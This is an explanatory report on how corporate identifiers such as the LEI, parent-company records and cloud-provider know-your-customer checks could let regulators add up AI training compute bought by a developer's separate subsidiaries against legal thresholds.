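# Business identifiers for linking AI developers and their subsidiaries in compute accounting

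## Why compute may have to be counted across companies

Business identifiers are codes that registries and standards bodies assign to companies so that people who keep separate records can tell when they are dealing with the same firm. Some AI laws apply only once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train a model, and these codes might help count that amount. A business group may contain hundreds of companies, each able to sign contracts and buy computation in its own name, so a regulator or cloud company that wants the group's total has to know which buyers belong together. No compute-reporting rule is yet known to rely on a corporate identifier, so much of the evidence on whether one could work comes from finance, company registers and export controls.

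### Training compute and its thresholds

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits the training data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of this arithmetic, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes as the number of operations required to train the model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one basic piece of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A FLOP count is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the count to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's speed to the car's speed.

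A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk and brings extra duties. Both laws count the compute behind one model, including later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on narrower data).

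Compute is attractive as a legal trigger because, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, it is detectable, quantifiable and excludable, meaning that suppliers can withhold it. Pistillo and colleagues add that developers can estimate it before training starts. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though, and they would use a threshold as a filter to select models for closer examination. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, calling compute a useful proxy until measures of capability mature. If the compute figure covers only part of a model's training, the filter can miss that model without anyone noticing.

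The arithmetic itself is simple. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives developers two methods. The first works from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L how long they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieved. In one worked example, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer with the same chips and utilisation would reach California's threshold after roughly 56 million chip-hours.

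The second method calculates C from the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, C is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens comes out at about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. This method needs no invoices or list of companies, and it works regardless of who paid for the chips. But usually only the developer knows both P and D, so everyone else has to rely on the developer's stated figures or work from hardware and purchases.

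### Compute accounting

Compute accounting covers measuring compute, recording it, and attributing it to a project or an organisation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University makes the most direct case for common standards in a commentary. CSET argues that standards would give organisations an established method for managing their compute budgets and would help outsiders oversee AI responsibly. Many large companies already log compute by project, and the big cloud companies give customers tools for tracking what they spend. But each company does this in its own way, and records sometimes do not match even between divisions of one company, which makes compute use hard to audit.

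CSET compares compute accounting to financial accounting. A company can keep accounts at several banks and still record all its income and spending in one set of books, because everyone follows the same accounting rules (in the United States, Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, or GAAP). Compute has no equivalent rules. CSET suggests that cloud companies issue usage reports in a standard format, so that a customer could add up its use across suppliers. It also calls on the standards bodies NIST, ISO and IEEE to start work with the companies that already have internal systems.

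*Training Compute Thresholds* and Pistillo and colleagues both found no agreed method of measuring training compute, and *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, called for consistent measurement. The Commission's guidelines have since filled part of this gap for one law. Under the guidelines, developers should, for instance, count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples, and leave out compute used for evaluations and exploratory research. But the guidelines fall well short of creating a common ledger, because a developer may use any method, provided that it documents its assumptions and the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30%.

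The banking comparison is also limited because a company consolidating its bank accounts knows which accounts are its own. A regulator with usage reports from five cloud companies in a common format could add up the figures, but it would not know which of the named customers share an owner, and therefore which figures to add together.

### Three subsidiaries and one model

Suppose a business group trains a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 20% more than California's threshold of 10^26. Its three subsidiaries, companies that it owns and controls, each buy 4 × 10^25 of those operations from a different cloud provider. Each provider therefore sees only 40% of the threshold amount.

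At the speed and utilisation of the Commission's H100 example, 4 × 10^25 operations would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 94 days. A provider would certainly notice a customer of that size, but it could not tell from its own records that the purchase was one third of a larger amount of compute. The three purchases also don't have to run at the same time. One company might pay for the first half of the main training run, the second for the rest, and the third for the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that follows. California's total includes the compute from all three purchases.

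A group may spread its compute purchases across several companies and providers for ordinary reasons. Groups inherit companies through acquisitions, set them up country by country, and buy from whichever supplier has chips available. To a provider, these purchases look the same as ones that a group has deliberately divided to keep each below a threshold, a practice called splitting, or structuring in banking.

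The number of buyers a group must split its compute purchases across depends on the threshold. In this example each purchase is four times the EU's figure of 10^25, so a provider checking for that amount would flag all three customers. To keep every purchase below 10^25, the group would need thirteen buyers instead of three, which is more trouble but still possible for a group with hundreds of companies.

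Splitting training compute among companies in a group does not change the total, so the model has still crossed the threshold, though at present people outside the group mostly cannot tell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed compute rules including the EU Act and a now-revoked 2023 US executive order. It found that none had an independent technical way to check reported training compute, or to catch developers who avoid a threshold by distributing training across reporting boundaries.

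*Training Compute Thresholds* argues that the exact method of measuring compute is not critical, because the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems fair for measurement errors, since the 30% error that the Commission allows equals about ten weeks of growth at that rate. Missing subsidiaries or buyers is a different kind of error, which better chip meters would not fix. Missing two subsidiaries out of three understates the total by a factor of three, or more than nine months of growth, and missing twelve buyers out of thirteen would be far worse.

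### The code, the parent record and the proof

A legal entity is an organisation that can hold rights and sign contracts in its own name. Under the international standard ISO 17442, the term includes parties that are responsible for their own financial transactions or have the legal right to enter into contracts independently, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier FAQs* (2024). GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, publishes the worldwide index of codes that identify legal entities. In the example, the subsidiaries and the company that owns them are each legal entities.

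"Affiliate" is broader than "subsidiary". A company's affiliates are the entities that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it, so the three subsidiaries are affiliates of each other as well as of their owner. SB 53 defines the term in the same way and includes control through intermediate companies. A corporate family consists of all the entities that pass a stated test of ownership or control, so its size can depend on the test. The entity at the top is the ultimate parent.

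People may mean any of three things by "identifying" a company, and a scheme can provide the first without the other two.

The main global code for identifying a legal entity is the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, or LEI. Under the rules of the LEI ROC, the committee that oversees the system, each code permanently belongs to one entity, even after that entity ceases to exist, and no entity may have more than one. A cloud provider that asks for the LEI can therefore distinguish its customer from a company with a nearly identical name, but it cannot determine from the code alone who owns that customer.

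GLEIF describes the two layers of LEI data as answers to the questions "who is who?" and "who owns whom?". The second layer names an entity's direct parent and ultimate parent. The direct parent is the lowest-level company that includes the entity in its consolidated accounts, which combine a group's figures as if it were one business. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the group. A regulator could use these records to see that all three subsidiaries have the same parent and add their purchases together. The records cover companies but not the people behind them, so Open Ownership's *Mapping Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation data* states that they are not beneficial ownership data.

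Someone also has to check that the record is true. Published accounts or an official filing might confirm a company's declared parent, or the company's own statement might be the only evidence. In the example, one wrong entry is enough to hide the group's total, even if every code in the file is valid. If the third subsidiary declares no parent, the regulator finds two related buyers with a combined 8 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold, and a third buyer that appears unrelated.

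### Model totals and family totals

Most thresholds, including those in SB 53 and the EU Act, are based on the compute used to train a single model. Even a complete and accurate record of which companies belong to the same corporate family would not give a regulator that figure, because adding up the compute those companies bought gives the family's total for all uses.

A corporate family's total compute can far exceed the compute used to train any one of its models, because the family also uses compute for failed experiments, evaluations and running its models for customers (inference). A single request takes little compute, but Pistillo and colleagues note that for a widely used system, inference can in time exceed training by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one family uses 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, mostly to serve customers, and trains ten models with 10^25 operations each.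 Another uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations, all to train one model. The first family's total is 2.5 times the second's, but only the second has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

An identifier helps directly only with the family total. Calculating a model total also requires knowing which computing jobs went into which model, and that information is in the developer's project logs, not in the identifier.

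The family total is still useful as an upper limit. If a family has bought less than 10^26 operations of compute in total, it cannot have trained a model above that threshold with purchased compute alone, and a regulator could leave it alone. The total can miss relevant compute, though, because a family may own chips that appear on no cloud bill or may build on a model that another developer has already trained. In the second case, the Commission's guidelines count the earlier compute towards the new model's total. A family total above the threshold doesn't show that any one model exceeds it, so it is at most a reason to ask the family about its individual models.

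The problem of the three subsidiaries has broadly three solutions. Buyers could use a shared identifier linked to records of their parent companies, so that anyone with usage data could group them. Cloud providers could check who their large customers are and who owns them, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes for customers above a compute threshold. Or the law could require the developer, which already knows its own affiliates, to count their compute and report the total. The choice depends on four disputed points: which ties make companies one group, who adds up figures that competing providers hold separately, how much of the reported ownership anyone has verified, and what happens when an owner hides its connection to a company.

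## The case for a shared company identifier

The simplest way to link compute purchases across separate records is to identify each company by the same code in all of them. A regulator could then match customers across providers and countries without comparing names and addresses, and use records of their parent companies to group them into corporate families. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) already serves both purposes in finance, so it is the obvious candidate.

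The main advocates of the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) are the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) and the Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC), the group of public authorities that supervises GLEIF. GLEIF is a not-for-profit foundation, but it runs the LEI system, which grows with every rule that requires an LEI, and the organisations that issue the codes charge for them. GLEIF's technical documents are the best guide to how the system works, but its claims that no other identifier will do warrant more caution.

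Companies are hard to match by name because those in one group often have almost the same name, and one company can appear under several spellings. GLEIF's guide for programmers describes a search for similar names, but GLEIF warns there that the matches rest on statistical similarity and don't guarantee that the identifier belongs to the right company. Two cloud providers comparing customer lists by name would have to check the doubtful pairs by hand. If both lists included the same identifier for each company, a computer could match them exactly.

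National numbers solve this problem only within one country. In *Response of the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation* (2024), a letter to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, GLEIF argued for the LEI over the Employer Identification Number, the tax number that the US gives to businesses. GLEIF acknowledged that FinCEN had asked about tax numbers for individuals. The argument fits compute better than it fit that question, because a group can rent chips in one country through a subsidiary from another, and the two countries' tax numbers are unrelated.

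Even a single government can have dozens of codes. A text that Publicnow (2024) distributed, urging US financial regulators to adopt the LEI, cites a 2018 count of up to 50 incompatible identification systems across 36 federal agencies. The figure isn't neutral, because GLEIF co-wrote the paper it comes from, but the pattern is familiar. Each agency sets up a code for its own purpose, and nobody can link the records afterwards. AI regulators in California, Brussels and elsewhere could easily do the same.

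A shared identifier could also reduce paperwork. Rowley (2026), GLEIF's head of business operations, writes in *Why Knowing “Who Owns Whom” Matters More Than Ever* that regulators can reuse reports only if companies are uniquely and consistently identifiable across systems. For compute, a developer would describe its corporate structure once, in its LEI records, and every provider and regulator would refer to that description.

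The LEI has also begun to spread beyond banking. In December 2022, US Customs and Border Protection and 13 partner agencies began a pilot to find a single business identifier that would help Customs pick out high-risk shipments. According to GLEIF (2023), Customs chose the LEI as "a foundational identifier" for shippers, suppliers, manufacturers and sellers, but the pilot also tested D-U-N-S numbers and a separate code for business locations. Still, tracing goods through several companies is more like tracing compute than most financial reporting is.

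### Origins in the 2008 financial crisis

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, regulators had no common code for identifying financial firms. Countries and institutions used their own codes. Lehman had traded through many legal entities, and regulators could not quickly add up what those entities owed to everyone else. Adding up the compute of an AI developer's subsidiaries is much the same problem.

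GLEIF's *ISO 17442 the LEI code structure* traces the idea to statisticians at the European Central Bank. Jean-Claude Trichet, then the bank's president, backed it after his experience with Lehman and publicly called for an international system in 2009. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, took on the design in 2011. In 2012, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard, and the G20 governments endorsed a charter that established the ROC. GLEIF was founded in 2014.

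Companies mostly obtained LEIs because financial rules required them. The US derivatives regulator has required the code since 2013, and EU rules on securities trading have done so since 2018. The LEI index passed one million records in 2017 and two million in 2022. By October 2025 it held about 3.1 million, based on the percentages given for GLEIF's data in *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2025). This reliance on financial rules matters for compute accounting because a subsidiary created only to rent chips may never trade a security or a derivative, and would then have no reason under those rules to get an LEI.

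### The 20 characters

One of the sample codes in GLEIF's programming guide is 5493001KJTIIGC8Y1R12. In the LEI ROC's description, which follows the 2012 edition of the standard, the code has four parts:

- **Characters 1–4 (5493)** are a prefix that belongs to the organisation that first issued the code.
- **Characters 5–6 (00)** are reserved and set to zero.
- **Characters 7–18 (1KJTIIGC8Y1R)** are the part specific to the entity.
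- **Characters 19–20 (12)** are check digits.

An LEI contains no information about the company, such as its country, industry or parent, so a firm can move its headquarters or change owners and keep the same code. The prefix doesn't show which issuer maintains the record now, because a company can transfer its LEI to another issuer.

The check digits catch typing errors. To test a code, a program replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and reads the result as one long number, N. The code is well formed if N leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97:

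N mod 97 = 1

For the sample code, N is 54930012019291818161283412712, and the remainder is 1. If someone typed the R as a P, the remainder would be 92 and the program would reject the code.

Replacing one digit with another, or one letter with another, always changes the remainder, so the test catches every such error. It also catches every swap of two neighbouring characters except 1B and B1, 2M and M2, and 3X and X3, because the two versions turn into the same digits (1B and B1 both become 111). Typing the letter O for a zero makes N one digit longer, and the test would miss roughly one such mistake in 97.

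A cloud provider could run this test on its sign-up page without contacting anyone, but the test doesn't show that the code belongs to the customer. LEIs are public, so a buyer could pass by entering the code of a sister company or an unrelated company. GLEIF has developed a digital credential, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), that addresses this. According to GLEIF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Organizational Identity*, the credential lets another party's computer check both the organisation's identity and the authority of the person acting for it. A provider worried about customers using another company's code could ask for the vLEI as well as the LEI.

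### Issuers, renewal and the identity record

GLEIF accredits and monitors the separate organizations that issue the codes, officially called Local Operating Units. Some serve one country while others take applicants from anywhere, and their prices differ. An entity applies to an issuer of its choice, supplies its details and certifies them. The issuer must check each entry against a reliable source, such as a business registry or private legal documents, before publishing the record.

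Only a legal entity, or someone it has authorised, may apply for its Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). A cloud provider that wanted all its customers to have LEIs would therefore have to make the code a condition of service or get each customer's explicit permission to apply.

The issuer charges a fee at registration and usually again each year, when the entity renews its record and confirms that the details are still correct. The fee is a nuisance for a small firm but negligible for a buyer of training compute. Each of the three subsidiaries in the earlier example needs about 22 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost more than $20 million even at a dollar an hour.

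If a company doesn't renew its record, the record lapses. The code still identifies the same company, but nobody has confirmed the details recently. Even a current record may be up to a year old, and a training run can start and finish between two renewals.

The identity record, which GLEIF calls Level 1 data, contains the entity's official name, its headquarters address and the address where it was legally formed. It also gives the dates of first issue and last update and, where they exist, the name of the official business register and the entity's number there. A regulator can use that number to look the entity up in the national register. When a company ceases to exist, the record should give the reason and, after a takeover, the LEI of the company that acquired it. So if a group merged two subsidiaries that were buying cloud compute during a training run, a regulator could still connect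 the earlier purchases to the surviving company.

ISO (2019) clarified in the second edition of the standard that a person acting in a business capacity counts as a legal entity and can therefore have an LEI. A sole trader who rents chips could supply one, unlike someone with a private cloud account.

### Parent records

The original system distinguished companies from one another but did not record which owned which. After a consultation in 2015, the ROC published a policy on parent data in March 2016. Issuers began collecting the data on 1 May 2017, and GLEIF published the first of it a week later. Regulation Tomorrow's *LEI ROC comments on delays in LOUs implementing parent entity data collection* (2017) reports that the issuers who were ready on time managed over 82% of all LEIs, and that the others expected delays of weeks or months. Companies that already had an LEI reported their parents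 at their next annual renewal, so GLEIF, in its *Level 2 Data* overview, expected records for the whole population in the first half of 2018.

Each entity has to report its direct and ultimate "accounting consolidating parents". Euronext, a stock exchange operator that offers LEI registration, defines the direct parent as the lowest-level legal entity that prepares consolidated financial statements including the child, and the ultimate parent as the highest-level one. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* specification for relationship records also requires the parent to consolidate the child fully, under the accounting standard named in the record. In a group with only two layers, the direct and ultimate parents are the same company. LEI.info, a reference site, gives the example of Bloomberg Finance L.P., whose accounts Bloomberg L.P. consolidates.

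People often call GLEIF's data on parent companies ownership data, and GLEIF's own slogan is "who owns whom". But a shareholder appears as a parent only if it consolidates the company in its accounts, however large its stake. GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* gives the committee's reasons for using accounting definitions. They work for both financial and non-financial companies, and the main international and US standards had moved closer together on which companies a group must consolidate. They are also public and widely used, and outside auditors regularly review how companies apply them. The committee knew that accountants had designed the definitions to inform investors, but judged that the practical advantages outweighed this drawback. These reasons don't establish whether the definitions suit compute accounting.

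Besides a pair of codes, a relationship record gives the type of relationship, whether it is active, the accounting standard, and the dates of registration and next renewal. It also gives the kind of document the issuer used to check the relationship and a grade for how far the issuer could confirm it. The relationship types cover parents, international branches and their head offices, and several kinds of investment fund.

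Two fields that a compute regulator would want are optional. One records when the relationship between parent and subsidiary began and ended. Without it, a regulator may not be able to tell whether a subsidiary already belonged to the group when it bought the compute or joined later. The other can hold a measure of the relationship, such as a percentage stake, but because it is optional, a regulator should not expect to find stakes in the data.

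### Reporting exceptions

An entity that does not name a parent must give a reason. Under GLEIF's *Reporting Exceptions Format Version 2.1* (2021), each exception links one LEI to one missing parent, direct or ultimate, and one reason, and may cite a law or regulation. An entity that names neither parent therefore files two exceptions.

A company can now give five reasons for not reporting its parent. The definitions below come from GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* page on exceptions and from *Definitions of the reasons for opting out of reporting parent relationships*, which the German issuer LEIReg published when the list was longer.

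| Reason | What the entity declares | Effect on grouping compute |
|---|---|---|
| Natural persons | One or more people control it, with no company in between that meets the definition of a parent | Two companies with the same human owner appear unrelated |
| Non-consolidating | Legal entities control it but do not prepare the consolidated accounts that would make them parents | A controller exists, but the data leave it out |
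| No known person | Nobody is known to control it, for instance because its shares are widely spread | Normal at the top of a listed group |
| Non-public | A law, a contract, a lack of consent or a risk of harm prevents disclosure | A parent probably exists, and someone has to ask |
| No LEI | The parent does not consent to having an LEI | A parent exists but has no code to group by |

All five can be honest. If a founder personally owns three companies with no holding company above them, each company correctly reports "natural persons", and a regulator who relies on parent records sees three separate families. The system records only parents that are legal entities with consolidated accounts, and these companies have no such parent.

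The "non-public" reason replaced five separate reasons: a binding legal constraint, other legal obstacles, harm from disclosure, harm that the entity could not rule out, and consent that it could not obtain. A-Team Insight's *Regulatory Oversight Committee of the LEI Revises Policy on Level 2 Data* reports that the ROC merged them in 2021 to make the data easier to use, after looking at which reasons companies used most. GLEIF applied the change from March 2022. The change was probably sensible for financial users, but it removed a distinction useful to a compute regulator, because a company whose national law forbids disclosure now gives the same reason as one whose parent refused consent. The optional legal reference may help if the company fills it in.

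A company can use this exception and keep its LEI in good standing. GLEIF states that an entity need not provide non-public relationship information to register or renew. A compute rule would therefore have to require the parent's name separately to obtain it in every case.

The ROC has also tried to gather data on parent companies that have no LEIs. In a pilot, issuers collected basic details about these parents and gave each one a temporary code, visible only to the ROC's member authorities. According to A-Team Insight, the extra data roughly doubled the information regulators had on parents. The ROC ended the collection because it judged that removing duplicates and fixing other errors would cost more than the data were worth. That judgment might not hold for compute. The financial version covered a population of millions, but few buyers acquire enough compute to matter under a 10^26 threshold,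 so a regulator could clean up their records by hand.

### From a cloud customer to its ultimate parent

Suppose a regulator holds usage reports from several cloud providers, each with the customer's LEI and the amount of compute it bought. A program could sort the purchases into families as follows:

1. Run the check-digit test and send back any code that fails.
2. Look up the code in GLEIF's index. Compare the registered name and address with those on the contract, and note whether the record has lapsed.
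3. Request the customer's ultimate parent. If the index has one, store the parent's LEI as the family code.
4. If there is no ultimate parent, request the reporting exception. For "no known person" or "natural persons", use the customer's own LEI as the family code. For the other three reasons, mark the family as unresolved.
5. As a cross-check, request the direct parent, then that company's direct parent, and so on to the top. The climb should end at the company found in step 3.
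6. Add up the compute of all customers with the same family code.

Step 4 also deals with a parent that buys compute in its own name. The company at the top of a listed group has no parent, so the program uses the company's own LEI as the family code. Its subsidiaries already carry the same code from step 3, so the program groups their purchases with the parent's. If a customer is an international branch, the program should first replace it with its head office, which is legally the same company.

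The three subsidiaries from the earlier example, which each buy 4 × 10^25 operations, show why the program needs to know each company's ultimate parent. Suppose a US holding company owns the first subsidiary, an Irish holding company owns the other two, and the same parent owns both holding companies. Grouping the purchases by direct parent gives totals of 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, both below California's threshold, while grouping them by ultimate parent gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it.

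If the third subsidiary reports its parent as non-public, the program should list it separately as a buyer with an undisclosed parent rather than treat it as an independent company. Adding its purchases to the other two subsidiaries' total would put that total over the threshold, so a regulator would know to question this customer first.

Software for most of this already exists. pygleif, a free programming library, has functions that fetch an entity's direct parent, ultimate parent, children and reporting exceptions. A regulator that knows the parent could therefore list its recorded subsidiaries and ask each provider whether any of them are customers. GLEIF charges nothing for the data and allows each user 60 requests a minute. At three requests per customer, a program could find the ultimate parents of 1,000 customers in 50 minutes, and an agency with a longer list could download the complete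 files.

The main programming trap is an empty parent field, which can have several causes. GDELT Cloud, a commercial service that resells access to such data, distinguishes three in its documentation. The company may have declared an exception, which is a known absence. It may have an LEI but no relationship data. Or the service may have failed to find an LEI for the company. A program that treated all three as "no parent" would undercount families without flagging the error.

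GLEIF does some of the cross-checking itself. Manolova describes tests for circular relationships, such as two companies that each name the other as parent, and checks whether a company and its direct parent lead to the same ultimate parent or the same exception. These tests can find contradictions between records, but not false records that agree with one another.

### Rival identifiers

The LEI has four main alternatives. D-U-N-S numbers come from Dun & Bradstreet, a US company that sells business information. The Unique Entity ID is the US government's code for organisations that seek federal contracts or grants. The European Unique Identifier, or EUID, lets EU business registers refer to each other's companies. Most companies also have a registration number from the country or state where they were formed.

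| Identifier | Operator | Coverage | Cost to the company | Openness | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEI | GLEIF and accredited issuers | About 3.1 million entities worldwide | Fee at issue and renewal | Free public data | Direct and ultimate consolidating parents, or a declared exception |
| D-U-N-S | Dun & Bradstreet | Hundreds of millions of businesses worldwide | Basic number is free | Proprietary, with most data sold under licence | Yes, as family trees based on majority ownership |
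| Unique Entity ID | US General Services Administration | Organisations registered for US federal awards | Free | Basic data public, with an opt-out from public search | Immediate owner and highest-level owner |
| EUID | National registers, linked by a European Commission system | Mainly limited companies in the EU and their branches in other member states | None beyond registration | Basic data free, with charges for some documents | No, though it links companies to their foreign branches |
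| National registration number | Each country's or state's register | Companies formed there | Part of registration | Varies | Varies |

D-U-N-S has by far the broadest coverage. Many firms that have never taken part in financial markets have a number, and cloud providers may already use Dun & Bradstreet's data to check customers' credit. The data includes corporate family trees that link individual sites to a "global ultimate" parent. A provider that only wanted to group its own customers might reasonably buy this data and use nothing else.

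The US government's experience with D-U-N-S numbers shows the problems a privately owned identifier can cause for a public reporting system. For years, any company that wanted a federal contract had to have a D-U-N-S number, so the government's purchasing records relied on a number that a private supplier owned. Agencies had to pay for the service, licence terms limited how they could reuse and publish the supplier's data, and changing supplier would have meant a new number for every contractor. In April 2022 the government replaced the D-U-N-S number with the 12-character Unique Entity ID, which it issues through its own registration site, SAM.gov. The government now owns the number and can invite firms to compete to validate companies' details.

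A compute regulator would face the same problem on a larger scale, because it would need several cloud companies, and perhaps several governments, to exchange records containing the identifier. A licence that restricted this exchange could prevent them from using the identifier to link their records. The LEI's data are open, which is probably its main advantage over D-U-N-S for this use.

The same episode is awkward for GLEIF, however, because the government wanted an open replacement for D-U-N-S and created its own number even though the LEI was available. But in 2024 US financial regulators proposed the LEI as their common identifier under the Financial Data Transparency Act, which calls for a non-proprietary code under an open licence. The text on Publicnow calls the LEI "the only choice" that meets this requirement. That may be right for the Act's criteria, but the procurement decision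 shows that a government can want an open code and still prefer one it controls.

The ownership definitions used with the Unique Entity ID would suit compute accounting rather well because they could include a parent that the LEI definitions leave out. Under US procurement rules, each bidder names its immediate owner and its highest-level owner, both defined by control instead of consolidated accounts. Signs of control include overlapping management, shared facilities and the use of the same employees. The highest-level owner is an entity that controls the bidder, directly or through others, and that no other entity controls. But bidders report their own owners, and the register covers only organisations that deal with the federal government, so a developer could rent any amount of compute without joining it.

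The EUID and national numbers are more useful alongside the LEI than in place of it. An EUID combines codes for the country and the register with the company's local number, so a regulator can use it to find the company's official file. But it can't identify a parent in the US or China. The US has no national company register, because the states register companies. An LEI record can include the company's local registration number, so a regulator could use the LEI to connect companies across borders and the local file to check the details of each one.

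### Identifiers in AI compute rules

No known law or proposal would require AI compute reports to include an LEI or any other company code, though a reporting template or technical annex could contain a requirement that has been overlooked.

GLEIF has not made the suggestion in its recent writing on AI. Its page on AI and organisational identity covers two other uses. The first concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for an organisation, such as making payments. A GLEIF working paper of September 2026 explores a credential that would tie an agent to a verified organisation and an authorised person, with limits on the agent's spending. GLEIF says the proposal needs further research and testing. The second use is a machine-learning tool that works out a company's legal form from its name. The closest match is the title of Rowley's article, which links parent records to "the Age of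 AI", but the article is about fraud and unreliable data and doesn't mention training compute.

The closest proposals concern customer checks by cloud providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* recommends such a scheme to the US government. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would require US providers to run customer identification programmes, and it defines a customer's beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership interests. A provider could use an LEI to identify a customer company, but LEI parent records list only companies, so the provider would have to identify the beneficial owner some other way.

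Adding the LEI to a compute rule would take little new technology. The law could require every buyer above a certain amount of compute to hold a current LEI and put it in the contract, and could require providers to include it in their usage reports. It would be harder to draft rules for buyers that report an exception. Under the existing system, they can renew their LEI without naming a parent, so a compute rule would have to require them to name whoever controls them, at least in confidence to the regulator.

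## The case for having cloud providers check their customers

A shared identifier works only if buyers register for it and name their parent companies. Compute providers are in a stronger position to get this information, because they sign a contract with each buyer, bill it for every chip-hour and can cut off its access. Another approach is therefore to require providers to identify their largest customers and those customers' owners. Banks have long had to do similar checks, called know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

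Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such checks for AI compute in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. One of their main concerns was a gap in export controls. The US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting them. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim preferred checks to a ban because a provider can limit or end a customer's access at any time, while nobody can take back an exported chip. They also expected the checks to support safety rules for developers inside the US.

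*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) then examined what providers could do in practice. It compares a provider to an airline, which has to verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse some people boarding. Egan, Heim and their colleagues focused mainly on who a customer is, rather than which customers belong together, so their checks need some adapting for compute accounting.

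### The proposed checks

Egan and Heim suggested that the threshold for checks should start at the amount of compute used to train the largest models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could convert these into operations and see when a customer was approaching the threshold. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would finish its checks before the customer crossed it, or end the customer's access.

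The checks themselves, which they adapted from banking and offered as a starting point for consultation, would go roughly as follows:

| Step | What the provider would do |
|---|---|
| Identify the company | Collect its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, directors and senior managers, board members, governing documents and a unique identifier |
| Identify the people | Collect the name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of key staff and all beneficial owners |
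| Verify | Compare the answers with government registries at home and abroad |
| Ask about purpose | Get a general description of the planned use, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets the compute |
| Assess risk | Compare the customer with sanctions and export-control lists, look for unclear funding or links to countries of concern, and report high-risk cases to the government |
| Monitor | Watch for larger contracts, or for usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose |
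| Keep records | Record which requests for large amounts of compute it granted or refused |

The unique identifier is one of eight items about the company, and Egan and Heim ask for it only "where applicable". Their example is a tax number, though an LEI would serve the same purpose. Either would help a provider find the right file in a register, but the provider would still have to read it, compare it with the customer's answers and find the people behind the company.

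Egan and Heim use FinCEN's test to identify a company's beneficial owners, who are people with substantial control of it or a direct or indirect stake of at least 25%. This test would reveal some links that LEI parent records miss, such as those between companies that a founder personally owns.

But the test works badly for subsidiaries of a listed company whose shares are widely spread. Nobody owns 25% of the parent, so the provider can only name whoever has substantial control, and that could be a different manager at each subsidiary. LEI parent records handle this case well if the subsidiaries have registered. A provider tracing an indirect owner would have to work through any companies in between, so it would often learn the parent's name anyway. Egan and Heim don't list the parent as something to record. Adding it would take little extra work and make the results far more useful for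 grouping customers.

A scheme meant to find related buyers has to start checking customers well below the amount of compute at which the developer's own duties begin. Suppose providers had to check customers only at California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The three subsidiaries in the earlier example each buy 40% of that amount from a different provider, so none would trigger even the 50% warning, and nobody would ask who owns them. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 operations, around what outside estimates give for GPT-4's training compute, would catch all three.

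### What providers already know

Most of these checks would use data that providers already hold. Heim and colleagues looked at the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. Providers commonly collect legal names, identity documents, bank and card details, tax identifiers and the IP addresses customers connect from. Egan and Heim add that companies already have proof of who owns them, because their banks ask for it.

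Customers can falsify much of this information. They supply their own names and addresses, and they can disguise where they are connecting from. Heim and colleagues also warn about websites that claim to use AI to make convincing photos of fake identity cards, and they expect the same methods could produce fake business documents.

Billing data records which hardware a customer requested and how many hours it ran. Heim and colleagues consider this data highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. The provider's own systems produce it, and the provider wants it to be accurate so that it gets paid. Even if a customer invents a company name, running 10,000 chips for three months will still appear on its bill.

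A provider can therefore be nearly certain how much compute an account has used but much less certain who is behind it. Grouping customers into corporate families depends on knowing who is behind each account.

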